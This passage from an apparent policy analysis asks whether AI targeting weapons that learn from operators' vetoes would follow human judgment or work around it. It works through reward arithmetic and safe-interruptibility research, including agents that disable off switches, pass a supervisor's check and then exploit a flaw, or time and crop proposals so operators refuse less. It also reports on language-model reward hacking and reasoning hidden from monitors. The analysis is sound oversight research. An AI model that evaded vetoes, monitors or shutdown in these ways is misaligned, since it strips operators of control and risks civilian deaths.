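A frozen model that people replace every two years is very different from one that updates itself, but the difference is smaller if people replace the model every day. Africa Command's six retrainings in five days come to one every 20 hours. If a proper test had taken three days, each version would have been out of date before its test ended, and three or four tests would have been running at once.

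The time a test needs depends on how rare an error it must rule out. Suppose testers want to be 95% sure that fewer than one proposal in a thousand is a civilian bus. If they check n proposals at random and find no buses, they need

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n of about 3,000. At a minute each, checking them would take 50 hours, or a full day's work for six people, and they would have to start again with every release. An army can save this labour by keeping 3,000 labelled scenes and running each new version through them automatically. But engineers usually retrain because conditions have changed, and old scenes are least informative about new conditions.

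Fast retraining therefore removes much of the practical difference between retrained weapons and weapons that learn in use, since the behaviour of both can move far from what was last fully tested. Retraining still has the advantage that somebody can refuse to release a new version, and a unit can return to yesterday's version if today's proposes buses as targets. An army that retrains daily and skips the full test loses most of the benefit, although it can still go back to an earlier version.

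The public evidence supports the sceptics' view that people are still involved in the steps between an operator's veto and a new model. How much protection this gives depends on whether those people have time to find a fault before the next release.

### The pressure to update faster

The January strategy treats speed as the main goal. It tells the department to "weaponize learning speed", gather feedback from operators "within days not years", and release updates faster than the enemy can adapt. It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracting and data sharing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that barriers in testing now count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

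A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive requirements that do not come from statute. The autonomy directive is department policy, so the board could arguably waive some of the directive's testing requirements, although federal law separately requires operational tests of major weapons. The Senate committee plans to write the directive's review process into law, which would prevent the board from waiving it.

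The strategy could also lead tools to adapt to vetoes without any learning software, because it bases future funding mainly on how much people use an AI tool and how the tool affects missions. If two companies supply target lists and operators reject one company's proposals more often, that company's tool will probably be used less and lose funding. The company's engineers will then have good reason to study the rejections and tune the next version to get more approvals, whether by making better proposals or by making ones that are merely easier to approve.

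Other Pentagon rules weigh against learning in use. The September software instruction directs each part of the department to verify an AI tool's performance before deployment and monitor it continuously in operation. Harper reports that a person must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A lawyer might argue that a model that updates itself is making such a change, but the rule deals with AI-written code and was probably not meant to cover self-updating models.

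Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a team called Project Agincourt will spend a year preparing for the command by linking operators with companies in fast cycles of adaptation. According to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, the command's approved mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems "to operationalize adaptation". The department aims to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. This requires legislation, but the memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

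In this mission, "adaptation" seems to mean that people change their equipment and tactics quickly. Neither the speech nor the memo, as Vincent reports them, calls for weapons that update themselves. But a command that measures its success by how fast it adapts will find relabelling and retesting slow, and continual learning and stored memory are both ways to skip them. Bondar and Mande also want the United States to learn faster, but they would have it experiment in training exercises first, with systematic evaluation after each mission.

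Rules can take longer to change than weapons software, which counts against the sceptics' advice to wait. The Pentagon took more than ten years to replace its 2012 directive, and the UN talks run until 2028. Engineers could add a log of operators' vetoes to a targeting tool in an ordinary software update. If the sceptics are right that no fielded weapon updates its own model, a rule requiring senior approval before one does would place almost no burden on armies today and would not divert testers from faults like the Lancet's.

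## Whether a learning system will work around vetoes

A system that learns from its operators' vetoes might follow their judgment more closely, or it might learn to give them fewer chances to refuse. The outcome depends mostly on how engineers record a veto and on what the software controls besides the choice of target. No fielded weapon is publicly known to learn this way, so the evidence comes from mathematics, small simulations and language models.

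### How vetoes change what a system learns

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The designers decide what earns reward. For the vehicle system, they might award points for each military vehicle destroyed. The software keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth and adjusts it after every attempt:

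Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

Here r is the reward from the latest attempt, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. If Q is 10, α is 0.1 and the attempt earns nothing, Q falls to 9. Over many attempts with a small α, Q settles close to the average reward.

Suppose the system can choose between two options. Option A earns 10 when it goes ahead, but the operator vetoes it half the time, and a vetoed attempt earns 0. Option B earns 6 and the operator never vetoes it. The option the system learns to prefer depends on whether the software counts the vetoed attempts.

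| Treatment of vetoed attempts | Value of A | Value of B | Option the software settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each one as 0 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Leaves them out | 10 | 6 | A |

If the operator vetoes A with probability p, a learner that counts vetoes assigns A a value of 10(1 − p), which is below 6 only when p is more than 0.4. An operator who vetoed three in ten proposals of A would therefore not change the system's choice.

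Whether the move to B is welcome depends on what A and B are. Suppose A means proposing vehicles near the market, where half the targets turn out to be too close to civilians, and B means proposing less valuable vehicles on open roads. Then the commander wants the system to move to B. But suppose both options concern the same vehicles. A means proposing each one early, which gives the operator thirty seconds to look, and B means waiting until the vehicle is about to leave range, which gives the operator three. Late strikes earn only 6 on average because they miss more often, but the operator approves them all. In this case, the system avoids oversight by moving to B.

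The rewards are identical in the two cases, so a learner that learns only from rewards moves to B in both. If it instead ignores vetoed attempts when learning, it stays with A in both cases and never learns to rush the operator, but it keeps proposing vehicles near the market, and the operator must keep refusing half of them.

### The "rogue drone" story

The best-known account of a weapon working around vetoes describes a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a simulated drone that had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. According to PolitiFact's summary of the talk, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked its operator when it received a "no-go". After it was trained not to kill the operator,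 it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

The Air Force denied the story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's correction of 2 June 2023, in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such an experiment. According to The War Zone, the story had served as an example of why the military needs to build trust in advanced autonomous weapons.

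The story is therefore no evidence about real drones. For it to happen, the drone would need to lose reward whenever the operator said no. It would also need to be able to attack the operator or the tower, and to have tried this at some point in training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a study of language-model agents, supports the need for the last condition. Reward training generally moved the agents towards whichever choice earned more reward. But when the researchers made switching to a different action rare in the initial training data, reward training did not teach the agents to switch and made switching even rarer.

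The drone would also have to be able to fire without approval. If it needs a "yes" before each strike, destroying the tower earns it nothing, because no approval can arrive. If it fires unless it receives a "no", destroying the tower means every attempt at option A earns 10. Requiring approval for each strike therefore removes the incentive to silence the operator, but not the incentive to influence the operator's answer, for example by proposing targets late.

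### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to let people stop a learning machine repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it fetched boxes. The proportions are the same as for options A and B.

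Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour. When someone presses the button, the robot follows a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as "stop moving". The learning process then handles the stop as if the robot had chosen it. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

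Whether an agent has this property depends on how it values actions with later consequences. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, and both move that estimate towards a target after each step:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually followed

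Here s′ is the next situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning assumes the best available action will follow, while Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if the operator imposed it.

In the vehicle system, the software might first choose when to propose a vehicle and then strike or hold fire. A veto forces it to hold, which earns 0. With the earlier numbers and ignoring γ, the two algorithms give opposite results.

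| Algorithm | Value of proposing early | Value of proposing late | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 6 | Early |
| Sarsa | 5 | 6 | Late |

Q-learning values an early proposal by the reward a strike would bring if it went ahead. From vetoes, it learns only that holding fire brings no reward. Sarsa instead averages the rewards from completed and vetoed strikes, so it learns to rush the operator.

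Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample for Sarsa, an agent can get a reward of 1 per step on a route where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step in a place where they never do. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the route is worth 2 if no one interrupts, and the other place is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the place without interruptions. A small change, called "Safe Sarsa", fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the update instead of the action the person imposed.

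The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and bounded rewards. They also assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely, and that its updates shrink on a suitable schedule. The result applies only in the long run, so interruptions can still bias the agent's behaviour before then.

The proof also has the agent ignore some interruptions at first and obey a growing share of them over time, a condition that is much harder to accept in a weapon. The reason for it is that if people always interrupt the agent in some situation, it never finds out what would have happened there, and learning may not converge. On one of the schedules that the paper permits, with its constant at the maximum of 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces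 that share but also slows the agent's exploration. No army could lawfully let a weapon ignore even a few vetoes near a clinic to find out what reward a strike there would bring. An army could do this part of the training in a simulator, but the guarantee would then cover only what the system learned there.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) also objects to the slow schedule. It considers switching off learning while someone holds down the button, but points out that the interruption can still limit the agent's reward if it cuts the trial short. It instead proposes feeding the agent simulated inputs during an interruption, so that the agent carries on in a virtual world.

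Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data is also likely to bias the agent. Suppose half the strikes near the market would be worth 10 and the other half would hit civilians and be worth −20. If the operator vetoes every bad strike and the software drops the vetoed attempts, its records show an average of 10. Without the operator, the average would be −5. An official who relied on those records could wrongly conclude that the system no longer needed an operator.

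Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, so the only problem is the effect of the interruptions. With a weapon, operators veto targets largely because the software is wrong about something. A safely interruptible system that earned points for destroyed vehicles would keep proposing vehicles near the market, since it would learn as if nobody had ever vetoed them. It would not resist the operator, but people would have to teach it about the market another way, for instance by labelling the vetoes with reasons and retraining it.

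The paper does weaken the general argument that any sufficiently intelligent machine must learn to resist being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong show that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible in a weaker, average sense. They leave open whether this works for methods that search directly for a good policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, lists one family of such methods, policy-gradient methods, as not safely interruptible unless modified. Developers widely use these methods to train language models with rewards.

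### What agents learn when someone changes their actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to any case where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent's policy specified. They add a function, P(a | π, s), to the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It gives the probability that action a happens in situation s when the agent follows policy π. The function can describe an operator's veto, a speed limit or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the software before letting it act.

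They identify two ways an agent can avoid such changes. It can steer towards situations where people interfere less, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also adjust its present behaviour so that it doesn't provoke interference, for instance by appearing easy to understand. In the vehicle system, the first might mean working in areas with poor radio links, and the second cropping the picture to leave out the clinic.

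Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms. One, Virtual Sarsa, works like Safe Sarsa, while another, Empirical Sarsa, learns from the actions that actually happened. A third, evolution strategies, tries many versions of a complete policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

In the main experiment, the agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The reward for honest work was 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw added 1 in each. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the simulated agent exploited the flaw, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3.

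| Algorithm | What it learned to do | Reward, if it gets the setting it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose reality and try to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stay in simulation and exploit the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Behave honestly in simulation, then exploit the flaw in reality | 3 |

Evolution strategies produced an agent that passed the supervisor's check and then did what the check was meant to prevent. No one programmed it to deceive, and the method includes no concept of a supervisor. Policies that passed the check and exploited a flaw scored highest, while an honest agent would have scored 2. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

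Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they earned the least, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. The same applies to vetoes, since a system whose proposals an operator keeps refusing is annoying, but everybody can see that something is wrong with it.

In a second experiment, an agent could press a button that disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. A third experiment showed the drawback of ignoring interference. The agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later actions random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. A drone trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa might similarly fail to allow for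 a damaged rudder.

These results depend on what the software records as its action. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would have avoided the whisky if its records had shown the action it asked for instead of the one carried out. The same is true of vetoes. In the vehicle system, the most natural action to record is putting a vehicle on the screen. The operator's answer then counts as part of the surroundings, so Q-learning values an early proposal at 5 and moves to late ones. Engineers could therefore choose an algorithm that is backed by a proof and still lose the benefit because of how they log its actions.

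Langlois and Everitt also mention earlier work by William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions. An army that uses a second program to screen proposals before they reach the operator could face the same problem.

### The off-switch game

In reward learning, a veto counts as a loss, but it also contains information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model in which that information gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. This is the best argument that learning from vetoes can improve obedience.

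In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve or refuse it. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose a proposed strike is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and holding fire is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, it can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

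If it defers to a perfect operator, who approves every good strike and refuses every bad one, it can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth twice as much, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. Now suppose the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Deferring is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 4, only when the operator's error rate e is below one third. Deferring is worth 6.8 if the operator errs 10% of the time, but only 3.2 if the operator errs 40% of the time.

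The kind of error matters too. If the operator wrongly refuses a share u of the good strikes and wrongly approves a share v of the bad ones, deferring is worth 8 − 8u − 4v. For an operator who approves everything, u = 0 and v = 1, so deferring is worth 4, the same as acting alone. A robot in this game therefore has no reason to bypass such an operator, even though the operator stops none of the bad strikes.

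*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The original model assumed bell-shaped beliefs and a particular formula for human error, assumptions the later paper describes as unrealistic in most cases.

The robot in this game treats a veto as evidence that the strike was a bad one, whereas the reward learner records only that it earned nothing. If an operator who errs 10% of the time refuses the strike, the probability that it was a good one falls from 0.8 to about 0.31, and its expected value falls from 4 to about −11. The robot should then hold fire even if the operator's radio fails a moment later, and it should propose fewer strikes of that kind in future.

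The robot benefits from deferring only if the operator's refusals depend on whether the strike is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person who switches off the robot with a random event such as lightning. If an operator vetoed half of all proposals at random, deferring would be worth only 2, less than acting alone.

The argument also becomes weaker as the robot learns. Suppose that after a season of vetoes, 98% of the robot's proposals are good. Acting alone now yields 9.4, and deferring yields 9.8 − 10.2e, which is higher only if the operator errs less than about 4% of the time. The robot would now bypass an operator who was wrong 5% of the time, although before the season it would have deferred to one who was wrong 30% of the time. If it were certain that a strike was good, it would bypass an operator who had any chance of wrongly refusing.

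Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some settings. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a weapon's operator has better judgment than a toddler, and the robot's confidence may be misplaced. If the 98% figure came from approvals by tired operators, the robot would be using people's mistakes as grounds to bypass them. They also warn that an agent that is overconfident about its aims will be hard to correct, while one that is too uncertain will be of little use. For a weapon, it would be safer to make approval a fixed requirement than to let the software decide whether asking is worthwhile.

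The paper also points out that its game has only one decision, and that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself. A weapon with cameras has such sources. The game also assumes that the robot aims at what is good for the person. A system that earns points for destroyed vehicles has a different aim, and deducting points for each veto would not correct it.

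### Evidence from language models

Google found an example of training that hid a fault instead of removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

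During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model went from about 11 unmentioned shortcuts out of every 100 at the start to about 46 out of every 126 at the end.

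Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the other run. Two small runs are too few to establish how often this happens, and a penalty on written reasoning is not the same as a veto. But the mechanism could apply to weapons. Training acted on mentions of hacking, which the supervisor could see, and these became rarer while hacking itself became more common.

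Penalising only a system's final output may still teach it to leave things out of its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which researchers penalised models only for what they wrote in their final answers, such as admitting to a kind of cheating. The models also stopped mentioning the penalised content in their reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. If a targeting system wrote a short explanation with each proposal, vetoes might teach it to leave out whatever had prompted operators to refuse.

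Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general explanation. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra reward g, a monitor detects the violation with probability d, and the penalty is c. Breaking the rule pays whenever

g > d × c

With g at 4 and c at 20, the agent gains from violations if the monitor catches fewer than one in five. The designers could lower that threshold to one in ten by doubling the penalty. But an agent that learns to evade the monitor reduces d, so more training can make it less safe. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes the related argument that repeated training removes the violations people notice while the others keep earning reward. It concedes that a tendency towards simple solutions would favour agents that always comply, since these don't have to work out whether anyone is watching. Both papers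 are about incentives, and neither shows how often real systems respond to them.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports how often a model committed violations over 48 attempts in each setting. After training for reward, the model committed violations on some tasks where it had shown none before. On one task, training led it to do more genuine work, but when it had only limited permission to use resources, violations that earned it extra reward also rose sharply. On another, its reported score approached the maximum while the actual repairs got worse. A commander who judged such a system by its scores would see an improvement on both tasks.

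There is also evidence that some of this behaviour has a simple remedy. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of the models cheated, in 88% of the matching attempts. When the researchers added one sentence that made clear which took priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

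This is encouraging for planning tools built on language models, which can be given a written instruction that an operator's refusal takes priority over the mission. It does not help with a small image-recognition model on a drone, which cannot process written instructions. The experiment also tested models after training, so it does not show whether a clear instruction would still work after months of further training that rewarded completed strikes.

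Developers and outside testers have recently reported that advanced models resisted shutdown or weakened the monitoring of their own work. Anthropic describes the effort to prevent misaligned behaviour as "unsettled science".

### What carries over to weapons

The arithmetic of options A and B applies to any weapon that learns from reward and loses reward when an operator refuses, even if its model isn't powerful. But the learning system must control something that affects the operator's answer, such as when a proposal appears or how the picture is cropped. If fixed code outside the learning system controls both, the system can't learn to misuse them, although it can still learn which vehicles an inattentive operator is likely to approve.

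The proofs apply less well to battlefields, because a battlefield does not have a finite list of situations that a system can revisit indefinitely, and enemies keep changing their behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong's results are still useful for choosing between algorithms, but they are not enough to certify a weapon.

Groups of drones add another difficulty. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interruptions can change the joint policy a server learns for all the agents it controls. Suppose a server sends strike proposals to two operators. The first refuses half of the proposals they receive, and the second refuses a tenth. If each approved strike brings a reward of 10, the average reward per proposal is 5 with the first operator and 9 with the second. The server could learn to send its doubtful targets to the second operator,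 and neither operator would notice anything unusual.

The findings on language models are most relevant to planning tools, which use similar models. They have little relevance to image-recognition software, which usually learns from labelled pictures and is not rewarded for completed strikes. Such software has no incentive to prevent vetoes unless somebody adds one.

People can add that incentive by choosing among frozen versions, much as the Pentagon might if it funded the tools that units use most. Suppose an army tries ten versions of the vehicle system each quarter, keeps the one with the most approved strikes, and has engineers build the next ten from it. This is essentially what evolution strategies do, except that people do the selecting. If one version happens to propose vehicles a little later than the others, it will get more approvals, and the next ten versions will inherit that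 timing. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, this kind of selection produced the agent that behaved well only while the supervisor was checking.

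## Whether a veto still expresses human judgment once the system adapts to the operator

An operator who refuses to strike a school bus has exercised judgment about that bus. An approval is harder to interpret if the system picked the vehicle, the picture and the score beside it after learning what this operator tends to approve. The operator may think as hard as ever but have less information to judge by. Experimental results on how readily people overrule AI vary widely, and none of the main experiments seems to have used a system that adapted to its users.

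### How approvals change what the operator sees

Suppose the vehicle system proposes strikes on the 100 vehicles with the highest scores each day. At first 80 are military and 20 are civilian: 16 buses and 4 covered farm lorries. The operator recognises 95% of the buses but only 20% of the lorries, which look much like army trucks. The operator therefore vetoes about 16 proposals, nearly all of them for buses, and about 4 strikes on civilian vehicles go ahead.

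The system then learns from these answers. Buses get lower scores because the operator keeps rejecting them, and lorries keep their high scores because the operator usually lets them through. If the system must still propose 100 vehicles a day and there are no more military ones to find, it replaces the buses with lorries. The operator now sees 20 lorries, vetoes 4 and approves 16. The system has stopped making the mistakes this operator notices, though it has no aim of deceiving anyone and the operator's eyesight and standards have not changed.

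The quota causes most of the harm here. Without it, the system would drop the buses and propose 84 vehicles, and about 3 wrong strikes would go ahead instead of 4. So a commander who demands a steady supply of targets can make useful learning dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related "triage trap" in institutions that value speed and throughput over deliberation, where software presents a single "best" target and the commander never sees the competing interpretations.

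Learning can also change what a confidence score means. When the system enters service, a score of 80% might mean 80% of such vehicles in the trials were military. After training on approvals, it means operators approved 80% of such proposals. A farm lorry could then appear with "80%" beside it because the operator has approved four lorries in five. An operator who treats that number as independent evidence will approve more lorries, and the score will rise again.

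Learning which pictures to show can have a similar effect, as with the tight crops that leave out a clinic. If operators approve proposals more often when they include thermal images, the system will show more thermal images, even though these may hide the farm's name painted on the door.

### What a lower veto rate can mean

A fall in vetoes from 16 to 4 per 100 proposals could mean that the system has improved, as a supervisor might reasonably conclude, but the same fall occurs in the lorry example.

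| | Wrong proposals per 100 | Vetoes | Wrong strikes | Share of wrong proposals the operator catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| After learning, if the system improved | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| After learning, if it only became more convincing | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |

If w is the number of wrong proposals and c is the share of them that the operator catches, then

vetoes = w × c

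wrong strikes = w × (1 − c)

The veto rate gives only the product of w and c, and many pairs of numbers multiply to 4. More months of veto data would make the figure more precise but wouldn't separate the two. The supervisor needs a separate measure of w or c, for example from planting proposals that testers know to be wrong. The arithmetic also assumes that operators never refuse a good target. They sometimes do, so some of the 4 vetoes might not be catches.

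A real improvement can also make the operator less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the vehicle system cuts its wrong proposals from 20 to 5, but the operator relaxes and catches only 20% of those 5, then 4 wrong strikes go ahead, as many as before.

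### Experiments on people who take advice from AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a tendency to reject a system's advice when it should be followed. Researchers have found both in military settings, so it is useful to ask which conditions produce each one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person had ten trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and gave an answer before receiving any advice. They could change their answer only in trials with advice, which came from a supposed AI or human analyst and was right or wrong at random.

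The people who knew least about AI changed their answer 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. Those with a moderate background in AI did so 25% of the time, and those with the most did so 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error, but the pattern suggests that brief familiarisation courses could make operators trust AI more without improving their judgment.

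Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The gap might come from military training, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

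The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That number probably overstates aversion, because the researchers counted everyone who did not switch, which seems to include people who had been right from the start. About half the advice was correct, so if the figure counted only real rejections, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

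Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained as when they described it as still in testing. That is sensible if the adviser stays the same. But a system that learns may change after its trials, and a careful officer will then go on giving it the trust that an earlier version earned.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance.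 They became more confident when the robot agreed and they kept their answer, even though its agreement carried no information.

By contrast, labels imitating image-recognition software made no statistically significant difference to Australian trainee officers' decisions to shoot or hold fire, whether the labels were right or wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees video clips of a stranger approaching a friendly soldier, only some of which carried labels. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and a sample of 81 could miss a modest effect.

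Much of this difference is probably due to how much people could see for themselves. The Australians could check the stranger's hands for a rifle, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. An operator of the vehicle system is somewhere in between, and a system that controls what the operator sees can move them closer to the conditions in which people deferred most.

The most realistic test is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared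 when the team gave participants more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But it also shows that the way a target is presented affects approval, so a system that learns from approvals could learn which presentations get approved. Approval may also depend on the operator. A reader's summary of the paper's tables, posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), lists vengefulness towards the enemy among the traits that raised approval. A system trained on those approvals would be trained on decisions influenced by vengefulness as if they were examples of good judgment.

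In the American and Australian experiments, the researchers fixed or randomised the advice, so no adviser changed in response to its users. Nothing published about the Israeli replica suggests that it learned from participants either. The aircraft and robot experiments also had people answer before hearing the advice. The operator of the vehicle system sees the proposal first and may never form an independent opinion, so these experiments could understate reliance in real use.

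An operator's own standards can also drift towards the machine's. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended, and also extended the bias to ambiguous cases. If the vehicle system learns from such an operator, each is training the other, and their growing agreement is weak evidence that they are identifying military vehicles correctly.

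### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of human supervision involved a weapon that did not learn. In two of its 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years and led the Army's later efforts to improve its operators' vigilance.

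Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army originally advised against using automatic mode, partly because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step, and the 1991 Gulf War convinced the Army that automatic mode worked. In 1992, Hawley warned against relying on it, but the warning had no effect.

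After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before each engagement. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order in effect gave permission to fire. The first available launcher destroyed the F-18.

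Commanders had added this human check to prevent another accident. It failed because the director did not know or did not remember how the system would respond. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered unwarranted because the crews had followed their training.

Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked for a review of the crews' performance. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

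The Patriot cases show that a person can have the power to stop a weapon and still misunderstand what it is about to do. They are not evidence about adaptation, because Patriot's software followed fixed rules. With a weapon that learns, even an operator who once understood it perfectly might come to misunderstand it within months as its behaviour changes.

### Why operator training goes out of date

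Training teaches operators which errors a system tends to make. Operators of the vehicle system might learn that it confuses buses with troop carriers at dusk, and start checking for a row of windows. Once the system stops proposing buses, that check no longer catches anything. The operators still remember their training, but it describes an earlier version of the software.

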